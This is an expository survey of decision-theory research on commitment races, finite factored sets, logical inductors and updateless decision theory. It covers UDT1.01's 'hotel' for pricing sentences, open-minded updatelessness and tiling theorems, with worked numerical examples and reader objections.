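The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that agents do not have to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided only that it commits before it examines the other side's commitment and does not use so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it.

The post describes two agents who each commit to a share of a pie before looking. If each claims 49%, there is no conflict. If each claims 51%, both destroy whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which their own share falls short of 51%. The final share x must then satisfy

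x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

so each gets 47%. More generally, if each claims d points more than half, each ends up with 50 − 3d percent. Two claims of 60% leave only 20% each, so the method works if careful thought brings the claims close together.

Four days after publishing, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose you resolve never to give in to an ultimatum. You could add an exception for opponents who made theirs before they could have known about the exception. Giving in to them is better than fighting, and it can't have encouraged them. But if everyone adds this exception, agents who commit in ignorance win again. A commenter argued that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, and that people will learn to expect such tricks. The author thought this might be right but was less certain than before that the races would end fairly.

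Similar questions came up in March 2026 in a discussion of acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate act on what they can work out about each other. An introductory essay argued that such a trade needs only information, not contact. In one example, you leave an apple somewhere, and the descendants of a vanished civilisation donate to your favourite charity in return. A reader pointed out that if the descendants check for the apple, their donation comes after it. If neither side can check, the donation has to depend on what you would do, and it is unclear how.

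Another commenter proposed a contract that is itself a program, whose output all the signatories agree to follow. The signatories would choose it for the values it serves, since they can't know what it will do until everyone has signed. The program would then compute a policy for the whole group. Nobody would gain by moving before the others, but they would all have to find the same contract.

### What a shared clock would change

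Kokotajlo notes that "first" and "later" don't refer to clock time in a commitment race. Each agent has its own timeline, and the order depends on which commitments it has learned about when it chooses. Suppose that on day 10 of your logical inductor you commit to going straight, and the other driver does the same on day 1,000 of theirs without having looked at you. You crash, even though you committed on a lower-numbered day. If they had looked on day 999, they would have swerved. The advantage of moving first therefore depends on whether one decision can influence the other, and numbering both agents' days on a common scale would not create that influence.

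A common clock could prevent some crashes. If both drivers accept that whoever committed on the earlier day goes straight, only one will, unless both committed on the same day. But the rule also gives each a reason to commit on day 1, when an inductor's prices may be arbitrary and a tie is most likely. If the drivers use different clocks and each finds that it committed first, both will go straight.

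Another proposal makes all commitments provisional for a fixed period, after which each party confirms or withdraws its own, depending on what the others have decided. The parties have to agree when the period starts and ends, so they do need a shared clock, though it can be an ordinary one. According to the proposal itself, the delay can set off new races.

Most of the problem would remain even with perfect timing. If Alice and Bob reveal their commitments at the same agreed moment, Alice still insists on $66.67 and Bob on $100, and the project cannot pay both.

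## Defining order by dependence instead of by a clock, 2021 to 2024

In 2021 Scott Garrabrant proposed ordering facts by what they depend on instead of by a clock. A shared clock would not show which of two agents' decisions can influence the other's. Garrabrant wanted to save the concept of time, which he took to be causality, from the causal loops that decision problems create, and he had been trying to do so for several years (MIRI, *Saving Time*, 2021).

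### Factors, histories and orthogonality

Suppose somebody sends one bit down a line that sometimes flips it. The four possible worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the sent bit first and the received bit second. A variable is any question whose answer sorts the worlds into groups, such as "What was sent?", "What was received?" or "Did the line flip the bit?"

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a factorisation as a set of questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one world. For a bit sent over a line that may flip it, "What was sent?" and "Did the line flip the bit?" form a factorisation. If the answers are "1" and "yes", the world is 10, meaning that 1 was sent and 0 was received.

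The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. One variable is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also contains at least one additional factor. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.

The history of the sent bit contains only the sent bit, while the history of the received bit contains both factors, the sent bit and the flip. The sent bit and the flip are therefore both strictly before the received bit. They are orthogonal, and neither is before the other. The strictly-before relation cannot form a loop, because no set is a proper subset of itself.

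This order depends on the factorisation. Any two of the three questions about the bits form a factorisation, and the remaining question then comes last. A fourth factorisation has the single factor "Which of the four worlds is it?", which gives all three questions the same history. A set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorisations.

MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, applies the definitions to the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the states of the cells on the initial board. A cell's history contains nine of these factors after one step and 25 after two. One cell is strictly before another if it belongs to an earlier step and is close enough to affect the other. A faster program for computing the later boards would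 change the running times but not the histories, which depend only on which initial cells affect each later cell.

If a variable is a factor, it is before another variable exactly when changing it alone can change the other. But in general, "before" is a weaker relation than influence. A reader of the talk imagined envelopes with numbers inside. Alice knows three of the numbers, and Bob knows those three and seven more. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, even if Bob opened all ten envelopes and then told Alice about three. The reader suggested that "before" means something closer to "depends on fewer basic facts". So "before" does not quite match any of the three meanings of "earlier" in logical time.

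Factors also give a way to define what would have happened if something had been different. Changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed always leads to exactly one world. Changing the received bit can lead to more than one, because one could either send a different bit or change whether the line flips it. Garrabrant suggests that this is why some questions about what would have happened have clear answers and others do not.

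### What one independence reveals

Suppose the line flips 10% of bits and 60% of the bits sent are ones.

| Sent | Received | Flipped? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 36% |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | no | 54% |

The chance of a flip is 10% whether the sent bit is 0 or 1. But the chance is about 14% if the received bit is 0 (6 out of 42) and about 7% if the received bit is 1 (4 out of 58).

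Now suppose we know these probabilities but not which bit came first. Let X be the first column and Y the second. "X xor Y" is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so it records whether a flip occurred. The usual methods for inferring causes from data, which Judea Pearl developed, start from the correlation between X and Y. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both, and two variables are not enough to tell which.

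Garrabrant asks whether X is independent of X xor Y. Here it is, and if we take this independence to mean that the two are orthogonal, it follows that X is strictly before Y:

1. Y and X xor Y together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of X xor Y.
2. X and X xor Y have no factor in common, so the whole history of X lies within the history of Y.
3. X and Y together determine X xor Y, so by the same reasoning the history of X xor Y also lies within the history of Y.
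4. The bits sometimes match and sometimes differ, so the history of X xor Y contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X.

The proof works for every factored set that fits the data, including those with hidden factors that the two bits do not reveal.

Moving from independence to orthogonality relies on what Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem. Two variables X and Y are orthogonal if and only if

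P(X = x and Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y)

for all values x and y, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. A more general version covers independence given a third variable.

The words "in every probability distribution" matter because two variables can be independent in a single distribution by coincidence. Another reader gave the example of whether a person is above the median height and whether they are above the median age. Suppose that 30% of people are above both medians, 30% are above neither, and 20% are above each one alone. The two answers then match for 60% of people, whether they are tall or short, and whether they are older or younger. Whether the answers match is therefore independent of each answer, so the test puts height before age and age before height. The coincidence arises because a median splits people in half, and the inference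 is only safe without such coincidences.

### Facts that determine each other

Pearl's methods have trouble with variables that determine each other. Suppose X′ is an exact copy of X, and Y is a noisy reading of X. Once we know X′, learning X reveals nothing more about Y, so a graph that shows every independence can have no arrow between X and Y. The same argument rules out an arrow between X′ and Y. The graph then leaves Y unconnected to either variable, although Y depends on both. *Saving Time* describes a similar difficulty when one variable is a less detailed version of another.

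In a factored set, X and X′ group the worlds in the same way, so they are the same variable and have the same history. The proof about the two bits relies on any two of its three variables determining the third.

A theory of logical facts must allow such relations because they are common in mathematics. The parities of two digits determine whether their sum is even, and the output of a program determines the output of every copy. However, if exact copies are treated as one variable, then in a version of Newcomb's problem where the forecast always matches the choice, the two have the same history. Neither is strictly before the other, so the definitions do not determine whether the choice controls the forecast.

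### When an agent has observed something

Garrabrant also uses orthogonality to define observation without mentioning when the agent learns anything. An agent observes that E is true, with respect to the outcomes it cares about, if two conditions hold:

- its choice is orthogonal to whether E is true;
- given that E is false, its choice is orthogonal to those outcomes.

The agent can then safely choose as if E were true. For example, suppose an agent chooses what to do if it rains. Its choice doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference if the day is dry, so the agent observes the rain.

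In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the first condition fails, because the contents of the closed box depend on the choice. In counterfactual mugging, the first condition holds, because the choice doesn't affect the coin. The second fails, because if the coin lands heads, Omega's payment depends on whether the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails has therefore not observed tails in Garrabrant's sense.

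Garrabrant does not discuss the version with a digit of π, but the definition also applies to it. Suppose the digit is even. If the set of worlds includes some in which it is odd, the second condition fails, as it did for the coin. If the set includes only worlds in which it is even, both conditions hold automatically, and the agent can ignore what would have happened had it been odd. The answer thus depends on whether to include impossible worlds, which was the original disagreement about the digit.

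### Reading an order from an inductor's prices

According to Garrabrant, one of the first ideas after the discovery of logical induction was to use Pearl's methods to infer logical causality from an inductor's probabilities. Garrabrant now considers that approach "doomed to fail" because so many of the variables determine each other. Factored sets seem much closer to working, but are "still far from ready".

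One could take a few sentences, look up the prices of all combinations of their truth values on some day, and test which sentences are independent. The main obstacle that Garrabrant names is a distribution in which four possibilities are equally likely. Two distant digits of π provide an example. If an inductor has no information about their parities, it should price each of the four combinations at about 25 cents. Consider three questions:

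- Is the first digit even?
- Is the second digit even?
- Do the parities match?

Any two of these questions are independent, and any two determine the third. No factored set can make all three orthogonal to each other, because a variable orthogonal to each of two others is also orthogonal to the two combined. The question about matching would then be orthogonal to the pair that determines its answer, which is possible only if the answer never varies.

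Garrabrant expects inductors to produce approximately this distribution many times, but does not know how to infer causes from it. The prices fit three factorisations equally well, each with a different question last. Garrabrant also considers it unclear whether a program can always decide if a given order follows from a list of orthogonality facts.

### Beyond finite sets

Logical inductors assign probabilities to infinitely many sentences, while most of Garrabrant's results are for finite sets of worlds. Garrabrant acknowledges this limitation and explains that a variable may have no history if there are infinitely many factors. For example, suppose the factors are infinitely many coin tosses, and the variable is whether heads comes up infinitely often. We can ignore any finite number of tosses and still determine the answer from the rest, so there is no smallest set of tosses that determines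 it.

Later work removes much of this limitation. *Countably Factored Spaces* extends histories, orthogonality and the order to an infinite list of factors for a broad class of spaces. *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* extends the link with independence to the general setting of probability theory. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) defines histories that are unique "almost surely", meaning the exceptions have total probability zero.

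Factored space models, which appeared in December 2024, build on these ideas to provide an alternative to causal graphs. They can represent both random and deterministic relations, at any level of detail. Their main theorem equates structural independence, the successor of orthogonality, with independence in every distribution in which the factors are independent. It generalises the classical theorem that links causal graphs to independence.

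Exceptions with probability zero are usually harmless, but they could matter for logic. If the truth of each of infinitely many sentences depends on a separate fair coin, every complete list of truth values has probability zero, including the correct one. Results that hold almost surely may therefore fail in the only logically possible world.

### Which worlds, and whose prices

Two further difficulties follow from the definitions, although Garrabrant's list of applications does not mention them.

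The first is that each logical fact has the same truth value in every logically possible world. If we include only those worlds, the facts' histories are empty, so each fact is before every other and none is strictly before another. This doesn't happen in the Game of Life because its initial board could have been different, but the definition of π has no initial board. To get a useful order, we have to include worlds in which some logical facts are false, and decide how likely those worlds are.

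An inductor's prices can supply these probabilities, but they change from day to day. Once the inductor has nearly settled a sentence, the sentence's truth value hardly varies, so its history is almost empty and it moves to the front of the order. An order based on prices therefore partly records what the inductor has already learned, as a clock would.

The second difficulty is that the order belongs to the reasoner that supplies the prices. Suppose an inductor assigns the following invented prices to the combinations of an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's forecast:

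| Choice | Forecast | First inductor | Second inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 54¢ | 54¢ |
| one box | both boxes | 6¢ | 4¢ |
| both boxes | one box | 4¢ | 6¢ |
| both boxes | both boxes | 36¢ | 36¢ |

The first inductor's prices match the probabilities for the noisy line. Under these prices, the chance of a wrong forecast is 10% whatever the agent chooses, so the choice comes before the forecast. Under the second inductor's prices, the chance of an error is 10% whatever the predictor forecasts, so the forecast comes before the choice. Moving two cents from one kind of error to the other reverses the order. An inductor's prices on any given day depend on its deductive process and can be arbitrary, so two inductors may well differ in this way.

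Inductors may agree more about long series of similar problems. Suppose that in an endless series of Newcomb problems, the four combinations occur with the first inductor's frequencies, and no efficient trader can predict which comes next, even using the market prices. Inductors then learn these frequencies whatever order their theorems arrive in, so they eventually agree that the choices come before the forecasts. Their prices for any single problem in the series may still imply the opposite order, or no order at all.

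## Early beliefs about late questions, 2024 to 2026

Policy selection requires an agent to consult its beliefs from an early day, but a logical inductor has few early beliefs. By day n, its traders have bet on a number of sentences roughly polynomial in n, and its prices for all other sentences may be arbitrary. An agent that looks up its inductor's day-20 beliefs about its current situation on day one million will probably find that no trader had bet on any sentence about it. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts on updateless decision theory with limited computing power, proposed a way for the early inductor to work out an answer afterwards.

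### Observations that thinking produces

For Diffractor, an observation is any data that affects what an agent does. An observation is plannable if the agent can write down a response to it in advance, such as "if it rains, take an umbrella", and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't. To choose the umbrella rule, the agent had to estimate how likely rain is and how much it minds getting wet. With other estimates it would have chosen another rule, so it was reacting to its estimates as it reacts to rain, but its list of rules doesn't include responses to them.

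For an agent that relies on a logical inductor, sensory data are plannable and the inductor's estimates are unplanned. The agent could try to plan for the estimates too, with a separate rule for each estimate it might get. But to choose those rules, it would have to estimate, for example, how an action affects utility in worlds where it estimates the effect at −0.02, if it takes that action in worlds where it estimates the effect at 0.03. The added rules don't cover these new estimates. Every extension of the plan requires more computation, whose results are again unplanned.

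The plans also become very large. An agent that will receive 20 bits has to plan for 2^20 situations, about a million. If its choice in each situation can affect every other situation, it has to estimate about 2^40 influences, or a trillion. Diffractor reduces this to roughly the number of situations by having each earlier self estimate only how much later choices affect its own expected utility, without working out how they affect it.

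Diffractor concludes that no agent can be updateless about everything, and asks for less. An agent that has thought for a long time should never do worse than if it had committed itself in advance to an action that depends only on plannable observations. The algorithm UDT1.01 is meant to achieve this by using the beliefs of different selves for different effects of an action:

- for effects on the future, its present beliefs;
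- for effects on the past, such as a predictor's forecast, the beliefs of the past self that expects to feel them;
- for effects on what happens in other branches, as in counterfactual mugging, the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in.

Another term corrects for mistakes that the earlier self expects the later one to make. In policy selection, a function f fixes the early day in advance, whereas here the day depends on which effect is being considered. For a digit of π, it may be hard to identify the latest self that didn't know the branch, because an inductor's price can drift from 50 cents to nearly $1 over many days.

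Diffractor reports a theorem that, in any plannable situation, mixing a little UDT1.01 into the agent's behaviour does at least as well as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. Diffractor calls the theorem's assumptions "concerningly strong", and couldn't get the algorithm to work with a logical inductor. Diffractor planned to give the full algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but the sequence lists only five.

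### Thinking time in proportion to the question

Diffractor supplies the missing early beliefs by replacing the inductor's table of prices with a program that answers queries. The later self sends a question, and the early self thinks and replies. The early self needs some time to read the question, but with unlimited time it would compute the digit, and its beliefs would no longer be early. Diffractor therefore lets its thinking time grow in proportion to the length of the question, and argues that a shorter limit would be unfair because anyone needs about that long to understand what Omega is asking.

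In Diffractor's version of the mugging, Omega asks for $10 if a digit is even and would have paid $100 if it were odd, so paying is worth $45 on average to an agent that has no idea what the digit is. Suppose the early self may use ten million steps (an invented figure) for each symbol of the number in the question, and that the answer is "even" every time.

| Question | Symbols in the number | Steps allowed | Early self's probability of "even" | Agent |
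|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third digit of π | 1 | 10 million | 100% | refuses |
| Trillionth digit of π | 13 | 130 million | about 50% | pays |
| Trillionth digit of π, with the position written as a trillion ones | 1 trillion | 10^19 | nearly 100% | refuses |
| Parity of 206,892,346 itself | 9 | 90 million | 100% | refuses |

The agent pays for the trillionth digit when Omega writes its position in decimal, and refuses when Omega writes it in unary, as a string of ones. At a thousand ones per second, Omega would need almost 32 years to state the unary question, and the early self can work out the digit in the meantime. Diffractor considers this a useful feature. Padding a question lets a rule with proportional thinking time imitate one that allows much more. (The known methods for computing π take slightly more than proportional time, so for positions far enough out, even a string of ones would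 not buy enough steps.)

But this also means that, as with proof length, whether a digit counts as early or late depends partly on the choice of notation. An agent and a predictor would have to agree on a notation before they could agree on which digits are worth paying for.

Diffractor expects the rule to "probably" give the right results in counterfactual mugging and in dealings with a much weaker agent that cooperates only if it can see that the stronger one will decide by quick, simple reasoning. A reader thought it mattered whether Omega worked out the digit before making the offer and whether it would really have paid, but not how much computation was involved.

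### A hotel for sentences

An ordinary inductor can't answer such queries one at a time, because it finds all of a day's prices together by solving a single fixed-point problem. If its traders could bet on every sentence, that problem would involve infinitely many prices and no program could solve it. It would also be impossible to check whether a trader with infinitely many bets had overspent.

Diffractor's solution is a hotel with infinitely many floors, where floor k holds all sentences of length k. Each day, a trader takes money from a bank on the ground floor and walks up. On floor k, it may bet on that floor's sentences, using only prices from that day or earlier for sentences with at most k symbols. It can spend the money it carried up plus whatever it left on that floor the day before. It then leaves some of what remains there and takes the rest upstairs. When the deductive process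 proves a sentence, the bank looks up how many shares the trader bought and pays out on the ground floor the next day.

To price a 12-symbol sentence on day 5, the algorithm needs the prices of all sentences of 1 to 12 symbols for days 1 to 5. It gets them by solving 60 fixed-point problems in sequence, one for each length and day, each with finitely many prices. The bank's payouts may require solving a finite number more. The algorithm can leave all other prices uncalculated until somebody asks for them. An agent can therefore ask on day one million for the day-20 price of a sentence that nobody had considered by day 20, and the algorithm will calculate what the price would have been.

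The hotel is one example of what Diffractor calls a dependency structure (P, c). Here P is a countably infinite partially ordered set, whose elements stand for batches of prices, and c assigns every pair of a sentence and a day to one of these batches. There are five conditions:

1. Finite below: for each x in P, only finitely many y in P satisfy y ≤ x.
2. Unbounded upwards: for each x in P, some y in P satisfies y > x.
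3. Finitely many sentences per batch: c assigns at least one pair to each x in P, but only finitely many.
4. No time travel: if c(φ, n) ≥ c(ψ, m), then n ≥ m.
5. A ground floor for each day: among the batches for day n, one is below or equal to all the others.

A trader's bet on φ on day n may depend on the price of ψ on day m only if c(ψ, m) ≤ c(φ, n). In the hotel, c(φ, m) = (|φ|, m), where |φ| is the length of φ. Pairs are compared coordinate by coordinate, so the bet may depend on that price only if ψ is no longer than φ and day m is no later than day n.

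Conditions 1 and 3 make every price computable, since each price depends on finitely many batches of finitely many prices. They also keep budgets finite, because a trader can receive money only from the finitely many batches directly below and can spend it on only finitely many sentences in each batch. Condition 2 ensures that leftover money always has somewhere to go, and a separate budgeting program determines how to split it. Condition 4 prevents prices from depending on later days, and condition 5 gives the bank a place to pay out. This is the best-supported part of the proposal. Diffractor argues for these points directly from the conditions and sketches a proof that every batch has at least one next batch above it.

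In the 2016 algorithm, no sentence comes before another within a day. In the hotel, short sentences come before long ones, so the order depends on both length and day. Neither a 5-symbol sentence on day 12 nor a 12-symbol sentence on day 5 comes before the other, and traders may not use the price of either when they bet on the other. This is a real order of influence, but only between prices, and the designer chooses it.

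### What the hotel costs

The restriction on what traders may look at rules out some useful bets. Suppose an agent values its prospects at 40 cents today, but today's price for a much longer sentence implies that it expects to value them at 60 cents later. In an ordinary inductor, a trader could buy at 40 cents, sell at 60 through a set of conditional bets, and keep the difference. In the hotel it can't, because that would mean using a long sentence's price to bet on a short one. One can merge the lowest floors so that traders betting on any sentence up to some length can use the prices of all the others, but that length has to be limited. Diffractor had relied on a forbidden bet to argue that agents would want to rewrite themselves to follow UDT1.01's rule, and hasn't found a replacement.

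Another problem is that a trader can push a sentence's price close to $0 or $1 with a fraction of a cent if hardly anyone else bets on it. An agent that defers to its early beliefs therefore needs a limit on how much its early self claims to be affected by later choices. Without one, a trader could claim at almost no cost that thousands of later decisions strongly affect the early self, and bad early beliefs would then control all of those decisions. Diffractor suggests making traders bid for influence in an auction. If each claim requires a $10 deposit that is returned only the next day, a trader with $100 can make just ten claims a day. How to build such an auction into the inductor is unsolved.

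The hardest limit concerns very long sentences. Suppose a trader starts with $1, finds nothing to buy, and leaves half of its remaining money on each floor. It never loses anything, but after 20 floors it has only about a ten-thousandth of a cent left, and a rival who carries one cent that far can set whatever prices it likes. A trader that leaves less behind can lose money. If it leaves a quarter of its money on the first floor, a ninth of what remains on the second, a sixteenth of what remains on the third and so on, it will carry half of its dollar upward forever and never get it back. No program can always tell strategies that lose money in this way from those that don't.

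A trader can instead spend its remaining money on a very long but obviously true sentence, which will eventually pay out. But if it buys a sentence of length one million on day 1,000, it may have to wait until about day one million for its money. It can therefore correct the prices of very long sentences only on rare days.

Diffractor is "pretty much positive" that for any constant c, the prices of sentences with up to c × n symbols become sensible on day n as n grows, and thinks, from memory, that this extends to any polynomial in n. Diffractor gives no proof of either claim. Diffractor also suspects, but can't prove, that any other method of giving an early self opinions about everything that might come up later would have the same problems. If so, beliefs about extremely late questions will be worthless however the agent obtains them, so it should ignore early selves that don't expect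 its choice to affect them, and consult a later one.

### Whether to be updateless about logic at all

If early beliefs about late facts are so poor, continuing to act on them may be a mistake. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski 2024) tests this with a mugging that repeats every week forever. Each time, Omega asks for $100 because of the same coin toss and says that it would have paid $10,000 a week had the coin landed the other way. An updateless agent still values each week's deal at $4,950, so it always pays. After 100 weeks it has lost $10,000. Demski expects readers to feel more foolish each week, particularly if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

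A second example, Lizard World, shows how an agent can fail to learn. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it will live on Earth, with a 1% chance that it will live among lizards who pay $1 million to anyone whose policy is to refuse all other counterfactual muggings. In advance, refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while accepting one mugging on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The agent therefore refuses on Earth, even after seeing conclusive evidence that there are no lizards. Decision theorists' usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega assumes that the agent's prior doesn't give worlds like this enough weight to make refusing the better policy.

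Demski's suggested remedy, Eventual Learning, resembles policy selection. At time t the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have after updating only on what it had observed by an earlier time f(t), where f grows without limit. With f(t) = t/2, an agent that sees a coin land in week 10 keeps paying for that coin until about week 20 and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always uses beliefs from before the toss, so it can keep paying. Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show what updateless agents lack, and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

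One reader replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since someone might refuse apples all their life in case a god rewards this after death. Demski answered that evidence can at least lower an ordinary Bayesian's confidence in such a god, whereas an updateless agent keeps using the original probability. Another reader expected that worlds rewarding a policy would cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that the post had overstated the problem, but still thought that imagined worlds would often outweigh what the agent knows about its own world.

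cousin_it objected that an updateless agent can simply plan to learn. Demski's answer uses an agent that is unsure whether puppies or rainbows are valuable, with even odds, and will find out before it acts. Puppies are worth 90 if they are what matters, and rainbows 100.

| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
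| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| make whichever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| make the other one | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the agent learns and acts on what it learns, as cousin_it expected. In the last column, it makes rainbows regardless of what it learns. Demski uses the term "nosy neighbors" for hypotheses under which other possible worlds matter. They can arise in an agent with beliefs about arithmetic, because computations in one world may be good models of another. Demski considers many of them nonsense, but doubts that one can remove them from a broad prior without learning.

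It remains unclear when an agent should stop paying for a digit. A reader suggested that it stop on the day it would have learned the digit if Omega had never appeared. Demski considered treating the two outcomes as branches that bargain with each other. Suppose each branch starts with $500, Omega comes five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches. Agreeing twice leaves $20,500 in one branch and $300 in the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Agreeing three times gives 6.1 million, and agreeing all five times gives zero, so the agent should agree twice. This result depends on assuming that both branches get nothing if the bargain fails. If the losing branch could keep its $500, it would never agree to pay, and Demski acknowledges that it has no motive to bargain.

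Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, thinks an agent should keep to its prior about the physical world but learn about logic. Exploring the physical world can lead into inescapable traps, so no agent can safely test every physical hypothesis. Computations are safe to test if one can ignore their side effects, and an agent with enough computing power can learn their results. Kosoy's agent would stop paying if Omega kept using the same digit, but would pay if Omega switched to a new digit every round or every few rounds. Kosoy still needs an exact definition of "new" and has left for future work a proof that such agents satisfy something like Eventual Learning.

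Cole Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects more strongly to early beliefs about logic. An agent that keeps acting on them may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found no agreement on how early the relevant beliefs should be. Some would go back to before the agent existed and assume no knowledge of the universe.

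Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it now knows, including mathematics, to decide which commitments to make from now on. Such an agent would commit to paying for digits it hasn't yet computed and refuse to pay for digits it already knows, so the cutoff would be the moment when it commits. That moment is definite but arbitrary. If the agent can rewrite itself as soon as someone switches it on, it may lock in the same ignorant beliefs that Wyeth wants to avoid. Wyeth hopes the agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself.

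The dispute is still open. The encyclopedia entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Agents that keep their own decision rule

A common argument for being updateless is that any other agent would want to rewrite itself. Demski pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't want to do the same. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove several theorems of this kind, called tiling theorems because the same decision rule repeats over time.

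The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport assume that the world is fair, meaning that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. A policy that involves self-modification then does no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. But such an agent never has to trust a later self, because it has already made all the decisions.

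The more informative theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time, still using its prior, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two thirds sure that its other press will be red, it presses red. The theorem has to rule out such cases by assumption. It also covers only self-modifications that change a single later response.

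Suppose the agent considers forcing its later self to take some action.

1. By fairness, this is worth the same as leaving the later self alone in a case where it takes that action anyway.
2. That can't be worth more than the best possible combination of a present and a later action.
3. The agent expects its later self to do at least as well as this by searching for the best combination, even if it can't yet say which action the search will pick.
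4. By the assumption about coordination, the later self will find the same action by considering its own choice alone, and the agent knows that it will decide in this way.

Letting the later self choose is therefore at least as good as forcing its choice. Step 3 is a strong assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Fairness is also a substantial assumption. A reader of Demski's 2024 post argued that a person's decision about how to program a machine may be correlated with other people's decisions, while the machine's decision a thousand years later may be correlated with those of other machines. Forcing a choice now and making it later would then have different consequences.

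These theorems don't model how an agent learns logical facts, so they don't show that it should be updateless about logic. Demski and colleagues explain why this learning is hard to model. If thinking changes all of an agent's beliefs a little, the natural candidate for a logical observation is its entire new list of beliefs. But a sentence stating all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence an inductor prices today.

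An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat, described in an appendix to *Understanding Trust*, fills this gap. The logical induction criterion doesn't restrict the prices of sentences too long for any trader to mention, so Eisenstat can choose them. Today's price of φ, conditional on tomorrow's list of prices being Q, is set to the price of φ in Q. The prices in the possible lists, weighted by the lists' probabilities, must then average out to today's prices. For example, if φ costs 60 cents today and the two possible lists price it at 90 and 40 cents, the first list must have a probability of 40% and the second 60%. Every overnight price change is then an ordinary Bayesian update on a single event, the arrival of a particular list.

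Eisenstat's construction thus gives an updateless agent the record of observations that an ordinary inductor lacks, but the record has only one entry per day, which combines everything the inductor learned that day. An agent can go back to the day before it learned a digit, but it can't remove the digit and keep the rest of what it learned that day. The conditions also permit a useless solution, in which the inductor is certain every day that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, so it gave probability zero to any change that occurs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the prices of long sentences would yield a tiling theorem for agents that are uncertain about computations.

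A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption behind step 3. The agent may underestimate how well its later self will choose, provided the average shortfall goes to zero as it learns. It could make a full-sized error on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because by day 1,024 there have been only 11 such days, about 1% of the total.
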